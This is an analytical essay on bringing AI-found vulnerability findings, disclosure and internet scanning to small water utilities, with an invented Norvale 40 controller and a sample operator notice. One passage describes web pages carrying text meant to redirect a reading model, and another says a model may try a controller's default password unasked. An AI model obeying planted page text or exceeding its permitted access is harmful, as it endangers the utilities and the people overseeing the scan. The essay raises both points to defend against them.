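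Palantir's customers are large agencies with months of work for an embedded engineer, but the town has perhaps three days' worth. An engineer who traveled between utilities, as the rural water association's circuit riders do, would suit it better. If each of the 45,000 smaller systems needed three days, including travel, and an engineer could spend 180 days a year in the field, 750 engineers could visit every system in a year. That is a small number for a national program, but a single visit wouldn't keep a system secure for long.

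Skill is harder to supply. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* reports that many operators need more workers who understand how to protect physical systems, and that extra services and training don't fully solve the shortage. A recent graduate should not work alone on a controller that fills a town's water tank. A corps could pair each recruit with an experienced circuit rider or a retired water operator, and many water operators are about to retire. The model could help the recruit understand an unfamiliar controller program, and the partner would know what happens if the pump starts against a closed valve.

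### Changing a plant while it runs

Sabin asked how Anthropic's partners will test and install fixes without disrupting utilities. This is hardest at large plants, where hundreds of devices depend on one another. At the town's pumphouse, the precautions are simple and take most of a day.

Before the visit, the contractor tests the change on a spare controller, which can be a used one of the same model with the same version of the built-in software. The contractor loads the town's pump program, makes the change, feeds the controller simulated tank levels and checks that it sends the start and stop commands at the right points. One spare can serve all the similar pumphouses and can replace a controller that fails.

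Larger plants can use a digital twin, a software model of the plant and its controls. The Water Watch Center is working with Vanderbilt University to build twins of a few water systems, where AI agents will play attackers and defenders. In health care, the US government is spending more than $40 million on a program that includes digital twins of whole hospitals, according to Ee and Kraprayoon. Building a twin of every small pumphouse would cost far more than it is worth, and the twins would leave out any undocumented wiring in the cabinets. Twins make more sense for a setup that hundreds of utilities share.

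The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* notes that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same request can produce different answers. If the contractor tests a model's fix on the spare controller and then asks the model for it again at the pumphouse, the second version may be different and will be untested. The contractor should save the tested file and install that file.

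Next, the operator and contractor choose a maintenance window, a period when the pumps can safely be off. Suppose the town uses 90,000 gallons a day and its full tank holds 75,000, of which the operator keeps 30,000 for fires. The other 45,000 gallons would last about 12 hours at average use. Mid-morning on a weekday is a good time to start, because the heaviest morning use is over and the manufacturer's support line is open.

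Before anyone touches the controller, the operator fills the tank and tests the fallback by running each pump from the manual switch on its panel. If a switch doesn't work, they repair it before continuing. The contractor then copies the program from the controller, since the version on the contractor's laptop may be years old, and checks the copy for unexplained changes.

The operator and contractor should decide beforehand when they will roll back, meaning return to the old setup. If restoring the old program takes an hour and fetching a part takes three, the contractor should give up on the new setup by the eighth hour. Without a deadline, people tend to keep trying fixes until the tank is nearly empty. After a successful change, the operator should watch the pumps for a full day, because some faults appear only when the tank level falls overnight.

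### Contracts and liability

Security companies often cut an infected computer off from the network as soon as they see an attack. This is reasonable for a town's billing computer but dangerous for a computer that controls pumps. The contract should list what the company may do without asking. It could allow the company to disconnect the billing computer at any hour but require a phone call before anyone changes the pump controller.

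The list of permitted actions can also include cutting the modem's connection, once the operator has unplugged the modem for a day and seen the pumps run normally. The company could then stop an attack at 2 a.m. without waking anyone for approval.

Ticong recommends that contracts and written procedures identify which systems a provider may test and who can authorize advanced actions. It also recommends that providers keep enough records to review what the model did. If a tank overflows a week after a repair, those records may be the only way to tell whether the new setting, the old float switch or an attacker caused it.

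The town still has to answer to its customers and the state regulator no matter who made the mistake, and it may have little chance of recovering the cost. Service contracts commonly limit a company's liability to what the customer paid over the past year, which for a free service is nothing. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 generally shields individual volunteers at nonprofits from claims over ordinary carelessness. It doesn't shield the nonprofit itself, but a small one may have little money to pay a claim. AI developers' terms usually make the customer, here the service company, responsible for how it uses a model's output.

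So a free program can leave most of the risk with the operator, who is least able to bear it, and a careful operator may refuse help for that reason. The sponsor could set aside money for repairs that go wrong. To use invented numbers, if it paid for 500 visits and one in 50 caused $10,000 of damage, the fund would need $100,000, or $200 a visit. A fund of that size would make it much easier for a town council to accept the help. The sponsor would also get a record of which repairs fail.

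### Depending on one supplier

A supplier that serves many utilities can also harm many at once. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers at airports and other organizations around the world. A contractor with a good fix for a dozen pumphouses should install it at one, wait a week, and then install it at a few more.

Attackers can also get in through security products. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the security company Mandiant, which found that the four most commonly exploited vulnerabilities of 2024 were all in devices at the edge of networks, where the gateway that CISA recommends would sit. The contractor is a similar target if it uses one password for every pumphouse. Each site needs its own password, and the operator should be able to switch off remote access between visits.

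Having five companies gives the Water Watch Center some protection, because another can take over if one leaves or raises its prices. The foundation depends more on a single set of tools from Dragos. A service company that uses a frontier model should be able to finish its work with a different model, since a model can become unavailable, as Mythos 5 did in June.

The town should keep a folder in the town hall safe with most of what it would need to change suppliers: a clean copy of the pump program, a wiring diagram, a list of every device with an outside connection, and the controller's password in a sealed envelope. The contract should require the contractor to update the folder after each visit.

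## Sending finished findings instead of tools

A service company has to sign up each small customer and then send someone out. Sending a finished finding takes less work on both sides. The developer or a partner runs the model and checks its results, and the operator gets one page about one weakness, with steps to follow. The operator of the imaginary town never applies for access and may not know that a model was used.

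Sending findings also suits developers, because a report is harder to misuse than a model. In August Anthropic began building Mythos 5 into security products on this principle. People using these tools get a suggested patch or an alert, and can't ask the model for an exploit (The Next Web, 2026). But those reports are written for programmers. It wouldn't help the town to learn that its controller mishandles memory, or to receive a correction to code it has never seen. Somebody has to turn the report into instructions that one person can carry out in a pumphouse.

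### One flaw, from the model to the pumphouse

Suppose an invented controller, the Norvale 40, runs the pumps at 2,000 small water systems. It contains an open-source component that lets machines from different makers exchange readings. A frontier model reads the component's code and finds a mistake. The component multiplies several numbers in each incoming message to work out how much data to expect. If the numbers are large enough, the total exceeds what the component can store and wraps around to a small number. The component then accepts the message and writes data to the wrong part of its memory, which stops the controller. Anthropic (2026) has published a real flaw of roughly this kind in open62541, a component used in industrial equipment.

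The model's report gives the faulty line of code, an explanation and a test message that should trigger the flaw. A security researcher then has to reproduce the flaw, first by testing the component alone. Next they buy a used Norvale 40 and send it the same message, because the manufacturer may have switched off the part that contains the flaw. A researcher who skips this second test may waste the time of 2,000 operators.

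Once the flaw is confirmed, the researcher tells the component's maintainers and Norvale in confidence. Norvale has to work out which of its models contain the component, then write and test new built-in software for each, which could take months. Meanwhile, its engineers and the researcher look for a workaround, a step that blocks the attack without fixing the flaw. In this case the workaround is easy, because the attacker has to reach the controller over the internet and the town can unplug the modem.

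Finding the owners may be the hardest step. Manufacturers often sell through distributors and don't know which pumphouse a unit ended up in. Contractors know, and an internet scan can find the units that respond to it. The list will still have gaps, so the notice also has to be published.

### The page the operator gets

Everything in this notice is invented, including the phone number.

> **SECURITY NOTICE, MARCH 26, 2027**
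> For the person who runs the water system
>
> **Which device is affected?**
> The Norvale 40 pump controller, software version 4.1 or older, is affected. Someone on the internet can stop it, and your pumps won't start again until you run them by hand.
>
> **Do you have it?**
> Open the control cabinet. Don't touch the wiring. The Norvale 40 is a gray box about the size of a paperback with its name on the front. Take a photo of the label. If you have a different controller, you can stop reading.
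>
> **What to do today (about 30 minutes)**
> Fill the tank. Turn each pump's switch to HAND, make sure the pump runs, and turn it back to AUTO. Find the modem, the box with the small antenna. If your tank sends its level to the pumphouse through the modem, leave the network cable in and call us first. Otherwise, unplug the network cable that runs from the controller to the modem. Your phone will stop showing the tank level, so read the gauge morning and evening.
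>
> **How to repair it**
> Version 4.2 fixes the problem. Send this page and your photo to your contractor. Keep the cable unplugged until they have installed it.
>
> **If your controller can't be repaired**
> Norvale will not update units with serial numbers that start with A. If you have one, keep the cable unplugged and ask your contractor for a protected gateway or a price for a new controller.
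>
> **Who to call**
> Call 555-0142, 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., every day. The call and the help are free. To check that this notice is real, call your state rural water association at the number you already have.
>
> **How to confirm it worked**
> Call us after you unplug the cable, and we will check from outside while you wait. Then watch a pump start and stop once by itself. After the repair, ask your contractor to show you "4.2" on the screen.

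The page leaves out the severity score and the explanation of the flaw because the operator can't use either, and an attacker could use the explanation. A contractor who needs more detail can get it by phone.

The notice includes the sentence about the tank level because some systems carry that reading over the same connection. If the operator pulled the cable on one of those systems, the controller would stop receiving the tank level and might leave the pumps off or run them until the tank overflowed. Whoever writes the notice should sit with two or three operators while they follow it, since a mistake would reach 2,000 pumphouses at once.

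The "today" step would also have blocked an attack like those in July. A good test of a finished finding is whether its instruction would still be worth following if the flaw turned out to be less serious than the model estimated.

### What became of Glasswing's findings

Anthropic's own figures are probably the best public record of how findings move along this path. In May, Anthropic reported that Project Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about a month, mostly in software they maintain. Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself and publishes running totals for those. Each update replaces the previous totals, but *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces some of the May figures.

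| Open-source findings | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the possible vulnerabilities, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94 percent. The firms check the most serious-looking ones first, so the rate could be lower for the rest. Confirmed flaws also wait to be reported. Only 1,862 had gone to maintainers, although some of the others were duplicates. Another 3,225 reports went to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

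Anthropic wrote in May that progress is now "limited by how quickly we can verify, disclose, and patch" what the models find. Several maintainers had asked it to slow down. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported to them. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious bug at two weeks, but that average presumably covers only the bugs already patched.

VulnCheck, a security company, calculated that at the pace of the first two months Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report everything it had found. Between May and November Anthropic reported about 21 findings a day, and at that rate the remaining 32,900 would take more than four years. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because many of the findings are minor and some will turn out to be false. VulnCheck is more worried that attackers will find some of the same flaws before Anthropic reports them.

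The security writer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the whole account, complaining in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic's partial answer is a public ledger of hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document, and changing one letter of the document changes the whole string. Anthropic posts the hash while a flaw is still secret and the details later, so anyone can check that it didn't rewrite the finding. This proves that Anthropic had the finding by a certain time, but not that the finding was serious. Three of Anthropic's totals fell between October and November, largely because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates of others, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

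Companies repair their own code much faster. Anthropic says users of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they own the code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The Norvale 40 needs both kinds of repair, because volunteers have to correct the component before Norvale's engineers can put the corrected version into the controller.

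Even then the town isn't safe, because "patched" in Anthropic's totals means only that the maintainers released a fix. Nobody counts how many pumphouses have installed it, and the number could be zero.

Until May, the program's rules made this chain longer because a Glasswing partner that found a flaw in a component shared by dozens of controllers had to keep the finding inside the program. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic has since let partners share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry groups and the public at their own discretion, as long as they follow responsible disclosure practices. An ISAC can therefore ask partners for findings about its sector's equipment.

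### Equipment that nobody will patch

*We need to stop confusing compliance with security* (Udinmwen, 2026), published by TechRadar on November 30, reports that 42 percent of the security flaws in US water equipment have no fix, and that there are nearly twice as many such flaws as federal records show. The numbers appear to come from Securin, which sells vulnerability management and so benefits when the problem looks large.

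Securin's 42 percent is the share of flaws with no fix, not the share of utilities with equipment beyond repair. One unfixable flaw could be in a controller that no utility bought or in one that many use. Before quoting the number, a program should ask Securin how it chose the equipment and whether "no fix" includes flaws with a good workaround. A retired controller with an unfixable flaw and no outside connection is much less dangerous than a new one on an open modem.

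Still, the number is roughly plausible, given how long water utilities keep their equipment. Even if the true figure is half as large, the "no repair" paragraph of the notice will be the only one that matters to many recipients, so the author should write it first. It should also estimate the price of replacing the controller, including the part and a day of the contractor's time, because a town council can't decide whether to replace it from a warning alone.

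### Reports without a human check

Anthropic has responded to its backlog by sending some open-source projects its findings before anyone has checked them. OSS Scanner, which it opened on October 8, gives projects free periodic scans by its strongest models. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company opened the service because it had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities. Projects that sign up get each report as soon as the model writes it, with a demonstration of the flaw and suggested patches. Johnson reported that some projects had asked for everything the model found in their code.

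Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, pointed out that this solves a problem for Anthropic by moving the checking to the maintainers, and that whether it helps them depends on how much time they have. Anthropic seems to accept the point, since its *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

Sending finished findings works well for those projects. A maintainer knows the code, can run the demonstration on a laptop and will usually learn within an hour or so whether the flaw is real. If one report in ten is wrong, the maintainer can delete it after that check. The quality of reports has also improved. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes the Mythos-based scans the foundation received as specific, well reasoned and detailed enough to be useful.

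The town can't test a report, and acting on a false one means giving up the phone display and paying for a contractor visit. The model's severity ratings are also less reliable than its detection of flaws. Among the findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical and that reviewers had checked by May, 91 percent were real flaws, but only 62 percent were actually high or critical. If operators got the reports unchecked, more than a third of the "urgent" notices would be false or exaggerated.

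Checking a finding takes time, and the flaw stays open in the meantime, but two days of a researcher's work on the Norvale 40 comes to less than half a minute for each of its 2,000 owners. A laboratory test is harder to justify for a flaw that affects only one utility's unusual setup, and a phone call between the analyst and the contractor can replace it.

The program should make an exception when attackers are already using a flaw. If the workaround is easy to undo, the program should send it at once and say that it hasn't finished checking. This covers unplugging a cable but not installing new software on a pump controller.

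### How long to keep a flaw quiet

Researchers who find a flaw usually give the maker time to fix it before they publish. The convention has been 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. Researchers set a deadline because some makers would otherwise never fix the flaw.

Anthropic will shorten its disclosure deadline for flaws reported from January 1, 2027. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, these flaws become public after 30 days if they are high or critical severity and after 45 days otherwise, or when a patch comes out if that is earlier. A software maker that is close to finishing a patch can get 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes the full technical details. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure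 policy* (2025) has covered flaws OpenAI finds in other companies' software since September 2025.

On these terms, suppose Anthropic tells Norvale about the flaw on March 1, 2027, and Norvale releases version 4.2 on March 26, the date on the notice. The full details could appear around April 25. If the town's contractor has a three-month waiting list, the town would not get the repair until late June. For two months, anyone could read how to stop the town's controller, and the unplugged cable would be the town's only protection. If Norvale misses the deadline, the flaw could become public at the end of March with no repair available.

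The shorter deadline is defensible for most software. If other people's models will soon find the same flaw, keeping quiet for 90 days mainly protects the maker's schedule. The shorter deadline makes less sense for equipment that a technician has to visit. Anthropic's policy lets the company extend the wait before publishing full details when a patch is unusually complex to install or the affected footprint is unusually broad. A flaw in a controller at 2,000 pumphouses meets both conditions, so the intermediary should ask for the extension as soon as it hears about the flaw.

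The extension protects operators less than it used to, because an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the patched software with the old version. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* warns that models are very good at turning a patch into a working exploit, and that the time defenders have between the two is shrinking. The notice should therefore go out no later than the patch. An operator who hears about version 4.2 a month after its release may already have been attacked through the flaw it fixes.

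### Warning a few people early

An intermediary that knows about the flaw in early March could warn operators weeks before the patch, so they could unplug their modems while the flaw was still secret. This is the strongest argument for private warnings, but the more recipients there are, the more likely the notice is to leak. If each recipient has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is about 5 percent with 50 contractors and 86 percent with 2,000 utilities. Even a careful town may have to release the notice under a public-records law.

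A leak would do more harm than it once did, because the words "Norvale 40" and "don't let it receive messages from the internet" are enough for someone with a good model to start searching in the right place.

Publishing for everyone on one day is fairer because it reaches owners who are missing from every list and doesn't favor utilities with connections, but it also alerts attackers. For small operators, I would brief the maker and a few dozen contractors early and in full, send operators a page on the morning the patch comes out, and post the same page publicly that day. The advice to take controllers off the internet isn't secret and can go to everyone now.

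Security bodies use the Traffic Light Protocol to mark who may see a warning. Its labels run from red, for named individuals only, to clear, for anyone. WaterISAC's April bulletin to members on Claude Mythos was labeled clear. If a notice has a stricter label, a town's operator may think they can't show it to the contractor, the one person who can act on it. The notice should say in plain words who else may see it.

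A written warning also leaves a record. ComplexDiscovery's *Glasswing widens* argued in June that findings an organization had received but not repaired would probably count as evidence in a lawsuit after a breach, though no court or regulator had yet ruled on findings from Mythos. A town's lawyer might conclude that not receiving notices is safer. To address this, each notice should come with a step the operator can finish the same day and a phone call to record that it was done.

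### One notice for everybody, or one for each inventory

A general advisory takes little work to write and reaches people who aren't on any list. But if all 49,500 community water systems spent 20 minutes checking whether they had a Norvale 40, they would spend 16,500 hours to find 2,000 owners. Other notices would follow, about one a week if only 1 percent of the findings Anthropic has reported over the past year concerned water equipment.

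With an inventory of each utility's devices, the intermediary can send the page only to the 2,000 owners. The photos of cabinet labels that an agency collects in its first call already provide most of this inventory, and contractors' invoices contain the rest. The inventory goes out of date. It should hold only model names and phone numbers.

Software can match advisories to an operator's equipment, and the operator should never see the advisory files. The Common Security Advisory Framework is a standard machine-readable format for advisories, with the affected products, versions, repairs and workarounds in fixed places. CISA already publishes its industrial advisories in this format. A companion format called VEX lets a maker state that a product contains a flawed component but that the flaw can't do any harm there, which could save an intermediary from buying a used controller to find out.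 Product names are the weak point. If the advisory refers to an "NV40-1A" and the contractor's spreadsheet to a "gray Norvale," a person has to connect them once.

Intermediaries also need a way to decide which findings deserve a notice. Anthropic advises security teams to start with CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to be using, and to patch those immediately. For the rest, it recommends the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates daily how likely attackers are to use a given flaw in the next 30 days.

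Both rank only flaws that have a public identifier, so they can't rank one that is still secret. Neither would list the town's open modem, which is a setting and has no identifier. Carnegie Mellon University's Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization fits small utilities better. It produces a decision about when to act, from "defer" to "immediate," instead of a score. The decision depends on whether attackers are using the flaw, how exposed the device is, whether an attack can be automated and what a failure would do to people.

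### The federal clearinghouse

If every intermediary collected, checked and ranked the same findings, most of the work would be wasted. The US government has set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that might do this work once for everyone. An executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 told the Treasury Department to lead it, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and CISA. According to the law firm Steptoe (2026), its tasks are to keep different parties' scans from conflicting, to find and validate flaws, and to set priorities for repairing them and distributing patches.

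A July commentary in CyberScoop noted that the agencies missed the order's 30-day deadline. It warned that the clearinghouse could become a committee that finds more problems than it solves unless the agencies design it around patching. The White House launched the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle (Inside Privacy, 2026).

When Gold Eagle launched, officials hadn't settled who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). It can coordinate repairs but can't order a company to make one. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* reported that it is believed to rely on an existing reporting platform that the government runs with Carnegie Mellon. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle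 Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* describes CISA and the Treasury as having released it to handle reports at scale. There seem to be no public figures for how many reports have come in or how many repairs have followed.

Geller (2026) reported in August, in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that outside experts thought the government had promised too much, though they expected Gold Eagle to help organizations decide what to patch first. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, expects companies to withhold findings for fear of lawsuits, antitrust trouble and embarrassment, and wants Congress to give them legal protection like that in a 2015 law on sharing threat information. The consultancy Luta Security argues in *Gold Eagle* that most organizations still lack the basic internal processes to act on what such a program sends them.

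Gold Eagle could also become the country's most valuable list of unrepaired flaws. On December 1, financial regulators had to defend their security practices before a House committee after a breach of a Treasury system, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026). The breach is weak evidence about Gold Eagle's own security, since its reports may sit on Carnegie Mellon's platform rather than the Treasury's, but companies deciding whether to report their flaws will have noticed it.

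Staff who can turn findings into instructions may be harder to get than the findings themselves. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (Stimson Center, 2026) reports that the administration has proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027, and argues that patching already can't keep up with reported flaws. Gold Eagle is supposed to produce prioritized guidance that recipients can act on, but nobody has said whether those recipients include two-person water departments. An intermediary could find out with little effort by sending Gold Eagle the names of the ten most common controllers at its utilities, asking for every confirmed flaw in them, and counting how many come back with a workaround.

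## Scanning recipients' exposed systems for them

With finished findings, researchers start with a flaw and then look for the owners of the affected equipment. That doesn't help with the imaginary town's modem, which has no flaw to report. The quickest way to discover that the modem is open is to send it traffic. In a hosted scan, someone else does this from outside the operator's premises, so the operator doesn't have to install anything or use an AI model.

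Scanning is an old, inexpensive way to find systems exposed to the internet. Each service on an internet-connected device listens at a numbered port, such as 443 for most web pages. The scanner sends a short message to the port and records any reply. With free software and a fast connection, one computer can try a single port on every IPv4 address (the older, common type, numbering about four billion) in under an hour. Companies such as Censys scan continuously and let customers search the results, and attackers use these services too.

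A frontier model can't speed up the scanning much, but it could save far more time afterwards by helping to identify who owns each device that responds, such as a pump controller.

### Finding the town's modem

To use CISA's free vulnerability scanning, a utility gives CISA a list of its IP addresses. CISA checks them continuously for known vulnerabilities and weak settings and sends a weekly report, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases Vulnerability Scanning Testimonial Fact Sheet* (2026). The service covers "public, static IPv4s," meaning addresses that don't change, according to a CISA description quoted in techyes' *Cisa ransomware warning program*.

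The town could sign up and get a clean report because the scan missed the pumphouse modem. The operator would list the town hall's internet connection, if anyone there knew its address. But the modem's address belongs to the cellular carrier, the bill probably goes to the contractor, and the address may change whenever the modem restarts. CISA's August guidance, reproduced in *Feds’ Guidance on Reducing Internet Exposure* (gHale, 2026), tells operators to search under vendor, contractor and legacy addresses as well as their own. The town would need to ask the contractor for a list of its cellular lines, which would also cover the other pumphouses the contractor set up.

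A model could compile the address list from the contractor's phone bills and modem settings in a few minutes. A person should check each address against the original record before anyone scans it, because one wrong digit would send the scan to someone else's system.

A program can also start by scanning the whole internet and then look for devices that belong to the town. gHale lists the ports to try, including 502 for Modbus, a protocol used by many manufacturers' controllers, and 44818 for EtherNet/IP, which Rockwell's controllers use. A reply shows that an industrial device is there, but it rarely includes the owner's name, and the public registry of IP addresses lists only the carrier.

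Most systems found by scanning don't belong to water utilities. WaterISAC's *ICS/OT Threat Awareness* (2024) reports that Censys counted more than 40,000 exposed industrial control devices in the United States in 2024, but only about 18,000 excluding building controls such as heating. Even a device that responds like industrial equipment can be someone's hobby project.

Control screens, also called human-machine interfaces, are easier to identify. Staff use them to watch tank levels and start pumps. Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* reports that its researchers found almost 400 of them at US water facilities in October 2024. The researchers noticed a security certificate containing the word "SCADA," short for systems that monitor and control industrial equipment, on a group of unlabeled web servers. Each server's front page gave the product, the owner and the location, so a short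 script could collect these details in a spreadsheet. The researchers at first suspected a prank, but screenshots confirmed that these were water plants. Screens showing valves, pumps and temperatures can also belong to other facilities, such as breweries.

A model could do the same reading for thousands of devices with less helpful labels. If a screen is labeled "Elm Hill Tank," the model could search council minutes and the EPA's list of water systems for a town that owns a tank by that name. The result would only be a lead, because town names repeat from state to state and a contractor may have typed its own name in the owner field. Before anyone calls the town, a person should have two clues that don't come from the same screen.

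The model that reads these pages must also be unable to send anything, because a page can contain text written to mislead it, such as an instruction to ignore the page or contact a certain address. If the model can only fill in a spreadsheet, such text can at worst cause an incorrect row.

### Scanning people who haven't asked

Consent is simple when the operator signs up for scanning, but few do. WaterISAC's *Cyber Resilience* reported that 165 of about 168,000 water and wastewater utilities had enrolled in CISA's scanning in July 2023. A later CISA study drew on 7,791 organizations enrolled between August 2022 and August 2024, WaterISAC reported, but they came from every critical infrastructure sector. Even if all of them had been water utilities, they would have made up less than 5 percent of the sector's nearly 170,000 systems (Hinchman 2026, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, testimony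 for Congress's audit office). Like any open application, enrollment also misses operators who don't know they have a problem.

Since 2022, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has scanned every internet-reachable system hosted in the country without requiring owners to sign up, though they can opt out. The center also runs Early Warning, a free service that alerts organizations when their addresses appear in its threat data. National response teams in the European Union don't need a request to scan the publicly reachable systems of operators covered by the NIS2 directive, provided that the scan is non-intrusive and doesn't harm the service. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit, scans the whole internet daily and sends free reports to network owners.

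US law allows something similar, though the limits are unclear. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes access to a computer without authorization. In *Moulton v. VC3* (2000), a federal court in Georgia held that a port scan that caused no damage did not violate the act, but other courts don't have to follow that ruling. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind the states or prevent a utility from suing.

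The cautious rule is to look only at what any visitor would see and to stop at the login. Trying a default password breaks this rule, even if the manufacturer prints the password in the manual. To learn whether a stranger could operate the pumps, Censys's researchers read the code of each status page instead of trying the controls. The code showed whether the system required a login, allowed viewing only, or gave full control. Of the screens they found, 95 required a login, 264 allowed anyone to view them, and 40 gave anyone full control.

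A model asked to find out whether a controller is vulnerable may well try the default password, since that is the obvious next step. A written instruction not to do so is a weak safeguard. It is safer to give the model no way to reach the device and have a separate program connect to it, sending only messages from a fixed list.

Only the government can order an internet provider to name the customer behind an address. A law that took effect in January 2021 lets CISA do this when it has seen a specific vulnerability in equipment related to critical infrastructure and has failed to identify the owner itself. CISA must notify the owner within seven days of getting the name. techyes reports that CISA uses this power occasionally. The law suits the town's case, because the town's carrier knows who pays for the modem. That is probably the contractor, though, so CISA would still have to call the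 contractor to reach the town.

A program could scan all recipients lightly and reserve deeper tests for operators who have signed an agreement. Publishing the scanner's IP address and honoring opt-out requests would resolve most objections to the light scan. The program should call operators before honoring their opt-outs, because some won't realize that attackers will scan them anyway.

### Probing a controller without stopping the pumps

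The 2015 edition of the National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to securing industrial control systems gives examples of unexpected network messages disrupting industrial equipment. During a routine sweep to see which machines on a network were switched on, a nine-foot robotic arm on standby swung 180 degrees. Another sweep froze a system in a chip factory and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers. A gas utility couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours after consultants testing its office network strayed into the control network.

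These scans all ran inside the networks, where devices rarely receive messages from unfamiliar machines. Search services and attackers already probe an exposed controller all day, so one more short message adds very little risk. But if the controller happens to freeze the same afternoon, the operator will blame the people who called about the scan, and so will the next town's council.

The scanner can often avoid contacting the device by looking up its address in the records of a company like Censys, which show what replied to a recent scan. If the record is stale, the scanner can connect once to a single port, request the device's identification, and disconnect. The program should make these connections on a weekday morning, one pumphouse at a time, and skip any device model that has frozen before.

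Some vulnerability tests send a malformed message to see how the device responds. A technician should run these tests on the contractor's spare controller, loaded with the town's pump program, and not on a controller that is filling a tank. A model could help write the test, but the technician should approve the exact message before anyone sends it to a pumphouse.

### Why a third of the alerts could be wrong

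Suppose a program scans 10,000 devices that might belong to small utilities (all numbers here are invented). Of these, 200 are exposed control equipment at a utility, and the scan detects 90 percent of them, or 180. The other 9,800 are harmless or belong to somebody else, and the scan wrongly flags 1 percent of them, or 98. About 35 percent of the program's 278 alerts are therefore false.

A 1 percent error rate produces this many false alerts because harmless devices outnumber exposed ones by 49 to 1. The share of alerts that are false rises as exposed devices become rarer. If only 20 of the 10,000 devices were exposed, the same scanner would produce 18 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so 85 percent of its alerts would be wrong.

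Scanning a group of devices that are more likely to be exposed reduces the share of false alerts. Suppose the program begins with 1,000 devices installed by contractors who are known to use cellular modems, and 100 of these are exposed. The scanner would report 90 true alerts and 9 false ones, so only one alert in 11 would be false.

Having an analyst check the alerts before notices go out also reduces false notices. At 15 minutes each, checking the original 278 alerts would take about 70 hours. If the analyst catches nine in ten of the false alerts but also dismisses one in 20 of the true ones, operators would receive about 171 true notices and 10 false ones, or one false notice in 18. The analyst would have wrongly dismissed nine exposed utilities. Together with the 20 that the scan missed, 29 of the 200 would receive no notice. The analyst can reach some of the nine by sending doubtful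 cases to a caller instead of deleting them.

A model could read all 278 alerts in well under an hour, but it may repeat the scanner's mistakes if it sees only the same information. If the scanner flagged a car wash because its control screen shows "water pump 2," a model that reads the same screen may flag it too. A useful check needs new information. The best check is probably a phone call in which the operator switches off the modem for two minutes while the analyst watches whether the address stops responding. The caller has to ask first whether the pumps depend on the modem for the tank level.

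False notices cost more than the checking. If each one leads to a $300 contractor visit, 98 of them waste $29,400, while the analyst's 70 hours of checking cost $4,200 at $60 an hour. An operator who has paid for one pointless visit will also be slower to act on the next call.

### Getting somebody to act

Earlier attempts to warn operators had made Censys doubt that the utilities whose screens it had found would respond well, so it didn't call them. It wrote to the maker of the control software, which replied politely but made no commitments. It also gave the EPA a list with each system's address, its likely location and whether a stranger could control it. The EPA prioritized the roughly 300 open systems and worked through its regional offices. The agency also contacted the software maker, which this time began helping its customers close the screens and add stronger logins. A Censys researcher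 told IT Brew for *A cybersecurity firm uncovered hundreds of exposed national water facilities* (2025) that the company had been "essentially a data supplier."

The EPA and the State of Colorado did the same on a small scale in June 2025. An EPA scan found four old, exposed control units, and the state's drinking water staff contacted the four utilities that owned them. Many utilities had installed this model as early as the 1990s, and people commonly assumed hackers wouldn't bother with anything so old, according to the Colorado Water Quality Control Division's *Coordination with Public Water Systems on SCADA Vulnerabilities* (2025). All four utilities quickly removed the exposure.

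CISA sends notices of its own when it sees a weakness that ransomware gangs often use. Its regional staff call or email the owner with the device's maker, model and address, how CISA detected the problem and how to fix it, according to CISA's *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot (RVWP)*. In 2023 CISA sent 1,754 notices, and owners patched, protected or disconnected 852 devices afterwards, according to The Record's *More than 800 vulnerabilities resolved through CISA ransomware notification pilot*. Government bodies received 641 of the notices and health care 440, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over 850 Vulnerable Devices Secured Through CISA Ransomware Program*. The six sectors with published counts don't include water, and all recipients outside those six received 221 notices in total.

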